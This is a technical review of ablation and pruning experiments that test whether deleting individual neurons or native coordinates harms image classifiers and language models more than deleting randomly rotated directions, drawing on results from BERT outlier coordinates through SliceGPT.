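The replacement value matters more when more components are ablated. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when the experiment removed selected components of a language model. When it kept those components and replaced everything else, the model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases with zero ablation, 5% with mean ablation and 3% with resample ablation. The rate for zero ablation was higher partly because it also removed components that had suppressed the prediction.

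The two deletion curves must meet at both ends. At k = 0 nothing is ablated, and at k = n zero ablation leaves the zero vector in every basis, while mean ablation leaves μ. Only intermediate values of k can show whether the network depends more on its neurons than on the rotated axes.

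## Ablation results in image classifiers

Two papers from 2018 supply most of the evidence for image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues deleted increasing numbers of neurons to find out which networks are most easily damaged, and concluded that neurons that respond mainly to one class of image are no more important than others. In response, Zhou and colleagues used a different measure of damage and ran the full comparison between ablating neurons and ablating rotated axes.

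### Cumulative deletion in networks that memorize

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know why some networks do well on new images while others memorize their training images. They reasoned that a network that memorizes has more information to store and so uses more of its activation space. Damage in any given direction should then be more likely to destroy information the network needs.

Morcos and colleagues tested this on a fully connected network trained on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes). They trained some copies of each network on data with a fraction of the labels shuffled at random. A network can get shuffled labels right only by memorizing them. The researchers then set neurons to zero in random order and tracked accuracy on the training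 images. They could not compare the networks on new images, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to them.

Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer deletions than networks trained on true labels, although shuffling a larger fraction of the labels didn't always make accuracy fall sooner. Of 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and unshuffled labels, the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks, also trained on unshuffled labels but with varied settings, robustness to deletion had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy.

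These results compare one network with another, not neurons with other directions. A network that fills more of its activation space would be more sensitive to ablation along any set of axes, so the results could look much the same even if the neurons were no more special than arbitrary directions.

Morcos and colleagues tested random directions by adding noise to all the neurons at once instead of deleting rotated axes. The memorizing MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were again more sensitive. This suggests that their sensitivity is not confined to the neuron axes, but it does not test the importance claim, because the noise moves the activations along every axis together. If all the neurons had equal variance, the noise would have the same distribution in every rotated basis, so this method could not distinguish neurons from other axes.

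They set deleted neurons to zero because mean ablation did more damage. However, in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found a few cases in fully connected networks where mean ablation did slightly less damage.

### Damage to single classes

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the damage to each class separately. They used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. For a deleted direction u and a class c, let

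drop_c(u) = accuracy on class c before deletion − accuracy on class c after deletion.

The max class accuracy drop of u is the largest of these values over all classes. The overall accuracy drop is their average, because every class has the same number of test images.

One neuron in conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, responds to beds. Deleting it lowered the network's overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes changes overall accuracy by about 0.06 points, which is too small to show up in the earlier measure of overall accuracy. Deleting a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

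For more than half of the conv5 neurons, deleting the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single deletion lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Accuracy on some classes rose slightly after a deletion, but Zhou and colleagues saw no connection between those classes and what the deleted neuron responded to.

They then deleted groups of neurons, at each step adding the neuron whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Averaged over all the classes, removing five neurons this way lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen neurons made a negligible difference. This shows that a class depends on some neurons far more than on others, but the random baseline also consists of neurons, so the experiment doesn't compare neurons with random directions.

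Deleting a single neuron can substantially reduce overall accuracy. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a digit classifier with only 20 neurons in its first hidden layer. Deleting one of them lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80 points. Deleting another lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because of errors on the digit 1. In a layer this narrow, each deletion removes a large share of the activation space, so ablating a rotated direction might also do serious damage.

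### Neurons against rotated directions

Zhou and colleagues directly compared neurons with randomly rotated axes in conv5 of AlexNet and layer4 of ResNet18, the last group of convolutional layers in each network. They plotted the sorted damage curves for both the max class accuracy drop and the overall accuracy drop.

In both networks, deleting neurons clearly reduced accuracy on single classes more than deleting rotated directions did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the gap was so small that Zhou and colleagues had to enlarge the scale of those plots 1,000 times to make it visible.

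A small example shows why the two measures can differ so much. Suppose a network has four classes, and each relies on a different one of a layer's four neurons. Deleting a neuron lowers accuracy on its class by 20 points and doesn't affect the others, so overall accuracy falls by 5 points. Deleting an axis that mixes the four neurons equally might instead lower accuracy on every class by 5 points, which also lowers overall accuracy by 5. The max class accuracy drop, however, is 20 points for the neuron and 5 for the mixed axis.

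This is the first-order result about equal averages, applied to each class separately. Rotation changes how the damage is spread but not its total. The experiment therefore supports the importance claim mainly for single classes. It also supports a form of the alignment claim, because damage would not concentrate on particular classes if the information about them lay in arbitrary directions.

### Could chance explain the gap?

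The maximum accuracy loss over hundreds of classes is biased upwards by chance. A deletion that does no systematic harm to any class could still, at random, flip 2% of predictions from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. Some classes would then lose more correct answers than they gain, and the maximum is the largest of these net losses. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 50 test images each, a rough calculation puts the largest loss at about 10 percentage points on average. For Places, with 365 classes of 200 images each, it is about 4.

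Drops of 10 points on ImageNet could therefore be mostly noise. The drops on Places are less likely to be. Chance alone would produce a typical maximum drop of 10 points there only if about 11% of predictions flipped in each direction, which seems like a lot for removing one of 256 channels. If the drops were due to chance, it would also be odd for them to occur in youth hostels and bedrooms, since the deleted neuron responds to beds.

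Zhou and colleagues provide further evidence from an experiment they ran for another purpose. They trained AlexNet on Places five times from different starting weights. They then fitted a simple classifier on neurons from three of the networks to predict which class would suffer most when a neuron was deleted, based on what that neuron responds to. The classifier was right 38 to 39% of the time on neurons from the other two networks, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Its predictions would not be this accurate if the worst-hit class were usually a matter of luck.

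Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied VGG-16, a larger convolutional network trained on Places. They ranked the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer by how much deleting each one reduced accuracy on a class in the training images. They then deleted the top neurons and tested the network on separate images to guard against chance results. The task was to tell the class from all others, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

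For ski resorts, deleting four neurons lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and deleting 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Keeping only those 20 and deleting the other 492 left accuracy at 77.7%. Across all 365 classes, deleting the 20 most important neurons for a class lowered accuracy to 53.0% on average. So single classes do rely on a few neurons. But Bau and colleagues did not compare neurons with rotated directions, and a similar search through a rotated basis would also find some axes that matter more than others.

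In the original test, the same upward bias affects the results for both neurons and rotated directions, so the bias alone cannot create a gap if both kinds of deletion flip about the same number of predictions. If neuron deletions flip more, chance inflates their largest class drop more. A researcher could remove most of this problem by choosing the worst-hit class on half of the test images and measuring its drop on the other half, for both neurons and rotated directions.

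The experiment is also small. Zhou and colleagues describe only one random rotation, and by the 1/(B + 1) rule a single random basis cannot give a p-value below 0.5. A second rotation would probably produce a similar curve, because each basis contains hundreds of directions and nearly all of them mix many neurons. The choice of networks is a greater limitation, since AlexNet dates from 2012 and both networks are small by current standards.

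They also did not match the amount of activation removed, so part of the gap may come from a few very active neurons. Rotated deletions after a ReLU can produce negative activations, which would, if anything, have made the gap look smaller than it is.

### Networks with batch normalization or dropout

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether two common training methods change how much single neurons matter. Batch normalization rescales each channel using its mean and variance over a batch of images. Dropout sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training, so the network must work without them. The researchers compared a plain AlexNet trained on Places with one that had batch normalization in all five convolutional layers and another with dropout on half of the conv5 channels. The plain network already used dropout in two later, fully connected layers.

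Batch normalization lowered the max class accuracy drops throughout the convolutional layers and left the network's overall accuracy about the same. Dropout greatly lowered the drops for all conv5 neurons but raised them in conv4, the layer before, and reduced overall accuracy by 2%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that dropout spreads information about a class across many neurons.

Dropout might make each neuron contribute to more classes, or it might make the network less sensitive to the loss of any direction, whether or not that direction is a neuron. In the example with four classes, the neuron's maximum might fall from 20 points to 10 because each neuron now contributes to two classes, or because each class has a backup elsewhere in the network. Deleting rotated axes in the same networks would help to separate these explanations, but the comparison covers only neurons. Batch normalization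 doesn't remove the gap between neurons and rotated directions altogether, since ResNet18 uses it throughout and deleting neurons there still did more damage to single classes than deleting rotated directions.

Morcos and colleagues had also found that CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalization withstood cumulative deletion much better than those without it. Neurons in the batch-normalized networks were less selective for single classes but carried more information about the classes in total.

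Morcos and colleagues argued that a network trained with dropout can copy information to just enough neurons to withstand the fraction removed in training, which would leave it vulnerable to larger deletions. They trained digit classifiers with 10, 20 or 30% dropout, and accuracy barely fell until the deleted fraction reached the level used in training. Beyond that, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy quickly, as the argument predicts, but those trained on true labels remained robust.

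### The dispute over class-selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues drew different lessons about neurons that respond mainly to one class. Morcos and colleagues score a neuron's class selectivity as

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is its average activation on the class that activates it most and r is its average over the remaining classes. A neuron that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. The score is 1 if the neuron is active for only one class and 0 if it treats all classes alike. It is not a measure of total information, since a neuron that carries a little information about every class can have a low score.

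Selective neurons were no more important for the network's overall performance than other neurons. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from deleting a neuron was 0.095 in the digit classifier and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where selective neurons mattered less than others. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and Barrett (2018) summarized the result in a post for a wider audience, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, writing that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with confusing responses.

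Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding for overall accuracy but found the opposite for single classes, where deleting a more selective neuron tended to do more harm to the class it affected most. Both results can hold because deleting a neuron can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing the average over hundreds of classes.

Comparing neurons from different layers also complicates the results. Amjad and colleagues trained small networks many times on MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and CIFAR-10. When they deleted neurons from the whole network at once, neurons with little information about the class seemed important. Most of these were in the first hidden layer, where they supplied general features to later layers. Neurons in the second layer were more informative about the class, but many were redundant.

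When Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons within each layer, the relationship reversed. In networks with ReLU, deleting the more informative and selective neurons generally did more damage than deleting random ones. They describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. That can't fully explain the disagreement with Morcos and colleagues, who had also looked at layers separately and found no positive relationship. Batch normalization may be one reason for the difference, since Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it.

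### Can a network do without selective neurons?

To find out whether networks need to learn selective neurons at all, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss that rewards or penalizes the average selectivity S of the neurons:

loss = classification loss − αS.

A negative α makes selectivity costly, and a positive α encourages it. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds for each setting.

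In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy was still no worse than normal when selectivity fell to 0.12. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity hurt accuracy in every network tested, and a strong enough reward reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

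Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only rotated the network's selective directions away from the neurons. In that case, each neuron would look unselective, but some linear combination of neurons would still pick out a single class. They searched for the most selective linear combinations, and the highest selectivity they could find also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved to other directions.

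The last two convolutional layers were an exception, as their best combinations stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty. In those layers, lower selectivity in single neurons could partly reflect a change of axes. This affects how to interpret the comparison with rotated directions, which Zhou and colleagues ran at the end of the convolutional layers. If a late layer can express the same class information along other axes without losing accuracy, then its neurons are important because of ordinary training, not because the task requires it. Repeating the rotation test on networks trained with the penalty would check this directly.

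Selective neurons may still be useful temporarily. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 networks over 90 epochs of ImageNet training, each one pass through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

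Deleting selective neurons from the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first epochs of training than later. A strong penalty on selectivity in these layers reduced final accuracy if it applied from the start, but had little effect if it began even one epoch later. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons start out as crude shortcuts to the answer, which later layers can use while the network still behaves almost linearly. They suggest that the selective neurons in the trained network are left over from this phase.

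They also compared deleting the most selective neurons first with deleting neurons in random order. Random deletion did more damage in the early and middle layers of the trained networks, but deleting the most selective neurons first did more damage in the last group of layers. Some of the disagreement about selective neurons therefore comes from which layers are tested and whether accuracy is measured overall or for a single class.

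The rotation result is also limited to late layers, where selective neurons matter most. Brown and colleagues found that a random rotation disrupted the first few layers of their CIFAR-10 network less than later ones, even though the remaining layers could not fully undo the rotation. The gap between neurons and rotated directions may well be smaller near the input, but the published comparison does not include early layers.

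### Newer vision models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the rotation test on vision models from 2025 or 2026. Recent ablation studies mostly examine which neurons matter, rather than whether neurons matter more than other directions. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) intervenes on chains of neurons in transformers trained to classify ImageNet photographs and compares its method of choosing those chains with other methods. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) deletes sets of connected neurons from vision transformers and uses a random baseline. It measures lost accuracy instead of changes in the output scores, because layer normalization can shrink those changes even when the final decision is different.

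*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still lists the 2018 papers by Morcos and Zhou among its three closest precedents. Its experiments rank individual weights by size and test whether the largest are the most important, so they don't provide evidence about rotated axes either.

De Varda and colleagues report newer evidence for the alignment claim, a 2026 finding by Khosla and colleagues that the native axes of vision networks match across separate systems more closely than randomly rotated versions do. This suggests that the axes are not arbitrary, but it does not show how much damage deleting one of them would do.

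## Ablation results in language models

Deleting MLP neurons in a transformer may well do more damage than deleting rotated axes, because the neurons form a privileged basis. The residual stream generally has no privileged basis, so deleting one of its coordinates should do about as much damage as deleting any other direction.

The direct test for MLP neurons would be the one Zhou and colleagues ran on image classifiers, but no one seems to have published such an experiment on a large language model. The nearest evidence comes from studies that find small circuits of neurons or compare selected neurons with randomly chosen ones.

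### Small circuits of MLP neurons

Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for neurons that control subject-verb agreement. They used pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", that call for different forms of a verb. The margin is the model's score for the correct form minus its score for the other form. They rated each neuron's contribution to the margin on 300 training pairs, counting a neuron separately at each token position. They then took the highest-rated neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 other pairs.

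They then set either everything outside the circuit or the circuit itself to its mean activation. If M is the normal margin and M₀ is the margin with everything ablated, the two measures are

faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit intact − M₀) / (M − M₀)

completeness = (margin with only the circuit ablated − M₀) / (M − M₀).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, meaning that the model performs normally with the circuit alone and fails without it. Circuits of about 200 MLP neurons came close to both values, although the model has hundreds of thousands of them.

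Arora and colleagues also found that circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features when they rated the neurons with RelP. This method multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the paired sentences by a gradient from a linear approximation of the model. The neuron circuits were somewhat larger when they used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a range of activations.

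A short calculation, which is not in the paper, helps to interpret the finding that neuron circuits are about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The output is Wh, where h is the hidden vector and W is the MLP's second matrix. If g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the output, the gradient with respect to h is Wᵀg. For a change Δh in the hidden vector, the ratings satisfy

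Δh·(Wᵀg) = (WΔh)·g.

The left side sums the neurons' ratings and the right side sums the output coordinates' ratings, so the totals are equal. To first order, the neuron circuits are smaller because a few neurons account for more of the total. Consistent with this, Arora and colleagues found that ratings had a wider spread and more extreme values for MLP neurons than for other parts of the model.

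The hidden layer is also wider than the output, so more features may have their own neuron. A comparison with rotated axes of the same layer would rule out this explanation, because rotation changes neither the layer's width nor the total of the ratings.

In the same paper, Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions, such as "Which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and multiplied one neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2. For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

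Addition also relies on a small share of the neurons. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), a model still solved 80% of its problems when about 1% of its MLP neurons were left intact and the rest were set to their mean activations. Ablating some neurons increased the average margin in favour of the right answer but lowered accuracy, so the choice of measure can determine whether an ablation appears to help or hurt.

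### Ablating selected and random neurons

A model may need only a few neurons for one skill and still lose little overall performance when many are deleted. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) tested this in gated MLPs, where a hidden neuron's activation is

SiLU(a) × b,

with a and b coming from two separate matrices. SiLU is an activation function that maps 0 to 0, so setting either a or b to zero deletes the neuron. The experiments did this to as many as 1,000 neurons at a time, choosing them at random or by an importance score. Neither choice made the models collapse, and their predictions of text became only slightly worse.

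This is consistent with the results on circuits, because agreement and addition are single skills, while the quality of a model's predictions is an average over all kinds of text. Zhou and colleagues found the same contrast in image classifiers between accuracy on single classes and overall accuracy.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies a few "keystone" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose deletion makes the model's performance collapse. As a control, deleting the same number of random neurons within each type of weight matrix caused only limited damage. The keystone neurons are therefore not important just because they belong to an important part of the model.

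The gap between selected and random units can also be small. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested seven language models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each grammatical phenomenon, it identified the most relevant 1% of units across all layers and set them to their mean activation. Accuracy on new sentences fell by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for randomly chosen units, about three quarters as much.

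All of these controls consist of other neurons or units, so they cannot show whether importance is more concentrated in neurons than in rotated axes.

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, measured how well single directions in GPT-2 medium identified linguistic properties, such as whether a word is a plural noun or a past-tense verb. Neurons in the MLP hidden layer identified them better than the native coordinates elsewhere in the model. This is some evidence that linguistic properties align with MLP neurons, but the study did not test rotated directions or perform any ablations.

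### Native coordinates and learned directions

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests how well the residual stream's native coordinates isolate a concept that a model may use, compared with directions trained for that purpose. The experiments replace part of a hidden vector with the corresponding part from another input and check whether the output changes as expected.

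For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If a part of the vector holds only the carry, copying it from the second problem into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

The researchers tried five ways of choosing what to copy. The simplest copied the whole vector. Three others learned which components to copy, one using native coordinates, one principal components and one sparse-autoencoder features. The fifth, distributed alignment search, started from random perpendicular directions and trained the directions themselves. The table gives the percentage of replacements in Llama 3.1 8B that produced the expected output, averaged over layers.

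| What was copied | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Carry in addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 74 | 54 | 75 |
| Selected native coordinates | 69 | 47 | 68 |
| Selected principal components | 72 | 37 | 62 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 55 | 38 | 64 |
| Whole vector | 47 | 35 | 53 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that native coordinates can be useful units of analysis but that directions not aligned with them are generally better. They call any coordinate of a hidden vector a "neuron". The coordinates in these tests come from the residual stream or, in one task, from attention head outputs, so the results do not apply directly to MLP neurons.

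The learned directions' better performance is little evidence about whether the native axes are arbitrary, because distributed alignment search trains its directions to do well on this measure and so should beat a randomly chosen basis too. Principal components are a more relevant comparison because they are also a rotated basis, and the same method selected among them and among the native coordinates. Native coordinates did better than principal components on the carry and the continent, and slightly worse on the answer's position. A fairer test would apply the selection method to several random rotations.

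*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports substantial gains from methods that use nonlinear functions. A set of straight axes may therefore not be the best way to isolate a concept.

De Varda and colleagues fitted linear models to predict linguistic properties from the residual stream, using both the native basis and random rotations of it. In all 12 language models, the weights were concentrated on fewer axes in the native basis than in the random rotations. This suggests that ablating a native coordinate could affect some properties unusually strongly, but they did not test this by ablating any coordinates.

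Removing a direction fitted to a behaviour can also affect that behaviour far more than removing a random direction. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a fitted direction reduced the behaviour from 21 to 9 of 50 test items in one split of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction left it almost unchanged. The experiment did not remove native coordinates, so their effect cannot be compared with that of either direction.

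### Deleting outlier coordinates

The clearest ablation results for native coordinates of the residual stream concern outlier coordinates. Elhage and colleagues began their study after Tim Dettmers reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other coordinate.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, deleted such coordinates from BERT and related models, which learn to fill in missing words. Each layer of these models ends with a normalization step. For coordinate i, the output is

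yᵢ = γᵢx̂ᵢ + βᵢ,

where x̂ᵢ is the normalized value and γᵢ and βᵢ are a learned scaling factor and bias. Because each coordinate has its own γ and β, the architecture is not completely neutral between axes.

For most of the models, Kovaleva and colleagues called a coordinate an outlier if its γ and β were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. They deleted each outlier by setting its γ and β to zero in every layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of other coordinates, chosen at random, and averaged the loss over 1,000 draws.

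| Model | Outliers deleted | Loss of the intact model | Loss without random coordinates | Loss without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

The outliers also matter for practical tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT-base further on several language tasks and then deleted its two outliers. The model's score for judging how similar two sentences are fell by 44.1 points from 88.8, and its score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by about 28 points from 84. Deleting random pairs of coordinates changed these scores by at most 0.3 points on average. They report similar effects in other transformers, including GPT-2.

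However, the model can do the tasks without these coordinates. When Kovaleva and colleagues deleted both outliers before the further training, no task score fell by more than 2.9 points. Training evidently let the remaining coordinates make up for most of the loss.

### Random coordinates are not random directions

Kovaleva and colleagues compared outlier coordinates with other native coordinates, not with random directions, so their result directly shows only that native coordinates are unequal.

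Such a large inequality is still strong evidence that the axes are not arbitrary. Suppose the model represents an important feature along a direction unrelated to the native basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that each of the stream's d coordinates should then receive roughly 1/√d of the feature's magnitude.

If the axes were arbitrary, a typical one of BERT-base's 768 coordinates would hold about 3.6% of a feature's magnitude, and the largest would usually hold about 12%. Deleting a coordinate would remove 0.13% of the feature's squared length on average, and about 1.5% if it were the largest. Deleting two would leave nearly all of every feature in place, so it is hard to see how deleting one pair could nearly double the loss while deleting random pairs barely changed it.

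Deleting a random direction in BERT-base would remove on average only 1/768 of an outlier's squared value, so it would probably do little more damage than deleting a random coordinate. This prediction needs to be tested by experiment, because deleting a random direction also slightly changes all the other coordinates.

The positions of the outlier coordinates seem arbitrary. Kovaleva and colleagues found that copies of BERT-base from two public sources had outliers in different positions, some positive and others negative. The architecture allows this because swapping coordinates, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes. A rotation, unlike a swap, would spread each outlier over many coordinates.

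Deleting ordinary coordinates also does little damage for reasons unrelated to how much information they carry. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), zeroing 200 to 400 coordinates of a layer's representation usually left the error rate unchanged. In one test on Spanish grammatical gender, the error rate was 1% after zeroing 50 selected coordinates, but 49% after shifting the values of 50 coordinates chosen in the same way. Coordinates that look unimportant in an ablation test may therefore still influence the model when their values change in other ways.

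### Do outliers matter because they are large?

An outlier coordinate might be important because it carries information that the model needs, or because removing such a large value disrupts the other coordinates, for example through normalization. Suppose 767 coordinates have values of 1 or −1 in roughly equal numbers, and the last has a value of 30. The root mean square of the vector is about 1.47. If a normalization layer divides by the root mean square, setting the last coordinate to zero makes every other normalized coordinate about 47% larger in magnitude, even if the outlier carried no information.

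Zero ablation can also remove a constant that later layers depend on. If an outlier coordinate has a large bias βᵢ, its value may be far from zero on every input, so setting it to zero can cause the kind of harm Li and Janson call spoofing. A simple control would set γᵢ to zero but keep βᵢ, which holds the coordinate at a constant closer to its usual value than zero is. Kovaleva and colleagues found that both parameters contribute to the large values, in proportions that vary by layer, but they set both to zero together.

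The task scores suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Deleting coordinate 308 of BERT-base lowered the sentence-similarity score by 23.4 points but the grammatical-acceptability score by only 2.2. Deleting coordinate 381 lowered the same scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points. If the deletions simply disrupted the scale of the activations, both should have harmed the same task most. The results are easier to explain if the two coordinates carry different information or affect different parts of the computation.

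Massive activations, which are extremely large values, raise the same problem but occur on only a few tokens, whereas the outliers in BERT affected up to 95% of tokens. De Varda and colleagues, who cite earlier work on the effect by Sun and colleagues, found that in most of their models the first token, and often a final punctuation mark, had activation vectors orders of magnitude longer than those of other tokens. Including these tokens inflated the apparent advantage of the native axes, so the team excluded them. An ablation test could report results with and without such tokens to check whether a few positions produce the whole effect.

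*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaced a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and then removed the contributions of individual features. To separate the effect of the dominant direction from that of the rest of the space, it split each contribution into a part along the first principal component, which a few very large activations can dominate, and a part perpendicular to it.

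For the 50 most important features in GPT-2, removing only the parts of their contributions perpendicular to the dominant direction did 97.5% as much total damage as removing the whole contributions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 71.3%. Most of these features' importance therefore did not depend on the dominant direction.

A Qwen model gave a different result when the experiment removed 50 features together. Removing the whole contributions raised the loss by 5.65 nats per prediction, compared with 4.43 for removing only the parts along the principal component and 1.98 for removing only the perpendicular parts. Removing features together may explain some of the difference from the other models, because errors along a shared direction can add up.

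*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* also compares size with importance. Deleting high-norm neurons damaged Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but did not cause the complete collapse that followed deleting its keystone neurons. Large size can make a neuron or coordinate more important, but deleting the largest ones does not always do the most damage.

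## Pruning neurons and pruning rotated coordinates

Pruning extends ablation from single neurons to a large share of a layer. A researcher scores every axis by its estimated importance, permanently deletes the lowest-scoring fraction, and measures the remaining accuracy. Pruning is usually meant to shrink the network, so pruning studies focus on the least important axes, while the ablation tests on image classifiers mostly concerned the most important ones.

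In the earlier four-neuron example, the activation vector was (4, 0, 0, 0) and the network was right if the first coordinate exceeded 2.5. Deleting the last three neurons together changes nothing. In the rotated basis, deleting any one axis is harmless, but deleting any two leaves only 2 in the first coordinate, and the network fails. Deleting the first neuron does more damage than deleting any single rotated axis, but the neurons are still easier to prune, because a basis that concentrates importance on a few axes has more axes that can be deleted without harm. If a trained network is aligned with its neurons, pruning neurons should therefore do less damage than pruning random directions.

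The result also depends on the score used to choose what to prune. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2's MLP neurons either by lowest weight norm or at random. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token; lower is better) rose from 11.5 to 75 when they removed the 30% of neurons with the lowest norms, and to 102 when they removed a random 30%. When they removed 70%, it rose to 18,934 for the lowest-norm neurons and 1,126 for random ones. A poor score can therefore make a set of axes look harder to prune than it is, so a fair comparison uses the same scoring rule in every basis.

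### Rows, columns and rank

Consider a layer with n hidden neurons that computes

y = W₂φ(W₁x),

where φ is the activation function. Row i of W₁ produces neuron i, and column i of W₂ passes its activation on. Deleting the neuron makes both unnecessary, so both matrices shrink. Deleting a direction u after the activation function gives

y = W₂(I − uuᵀ)φ(W₁x).

The new matrix W₂(I − uuᵀ) is the same size as W₂, though its rank (the number of independent directions it can output) may fall by one. It still takes every neuron as input, so no row of W₁ can be removed.

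A matrix of lower rank can be stored as a product of two thinner matrices, but for a square matrix this saves space only when more than half of the directions are deleted. If W₂ is 1,000 by 1,000, deleting 100 neurons leaves it with 900,000 weights. Deleting 100 rotated directions leaves a matrix of rank 900 or less, and its two factors, 1,000 by 900 and 900 by 1,000, hold 1.8 million weights in total.

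Rotated axes are as easy to remove as neurons if the neighbouring weights can absorb the rotation. This requires φ(Qz) = Qφ(z), which ReLU does not satisfy for most rotations. When the condition holds, QW₁ and W₂Qᵀ can replace W₁ and W₂. The rotated axes are then the network's neurons, and deleting one removes a row of QW₁ and a column of W₂Qᵀ.

### Principal components in SliceGPT

No activation function acts on a transformer's residual stream, so the weights around it can absorb a rotation. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use this to prune language models. Their method relies on RMSNorm, a normalization step that divides the stream vector r by its length. Rotation does not change the length, so

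RMSNorm(Qr) = Q RMSNorm(r).

Each block's input weights can undo the rotation and its output weights can reapply it, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. For models with a different normalization step, the method first moves the extra operations into neighbouring weights. It then works through the blocks in order:

1. Run sample text through the model and collect the normalized stream vectors x.
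2. Add up the matrices xxᵀ to get C.
3. Take the eigenvectors of C as the new axes. Each eigenvalue is the total squared activation along its axis.
4. Rotate the stream onto these axes and delete the rows and columns of the weights that belong to the smallest eigenvalues.

The new axes are principal components computed without subtracting the mean. Ashkboos and colleagues found that the stream's main directions differed between blocks, so they gave each block ℓ its own rotation Q_ℓ. The part of the stream that bypasses a block then needs an extra matrix, Q_{ℓ+1}Q_ℓᵀ, to change from one basis to the next. Pruning shrinks this matrix too, but the model still has to store it and multiply by it.

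The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after the method deleted different shares of the stream's coordinates.

| Model | Intact | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 10.85 | 10.92 | 11.48 | 12.51 |
| OPT 66B | 9.33 | 9.43 | 9.57 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 5.89 | 6.64 | 8.12 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.32 | 3.69 | 4.25 | 5.05 |

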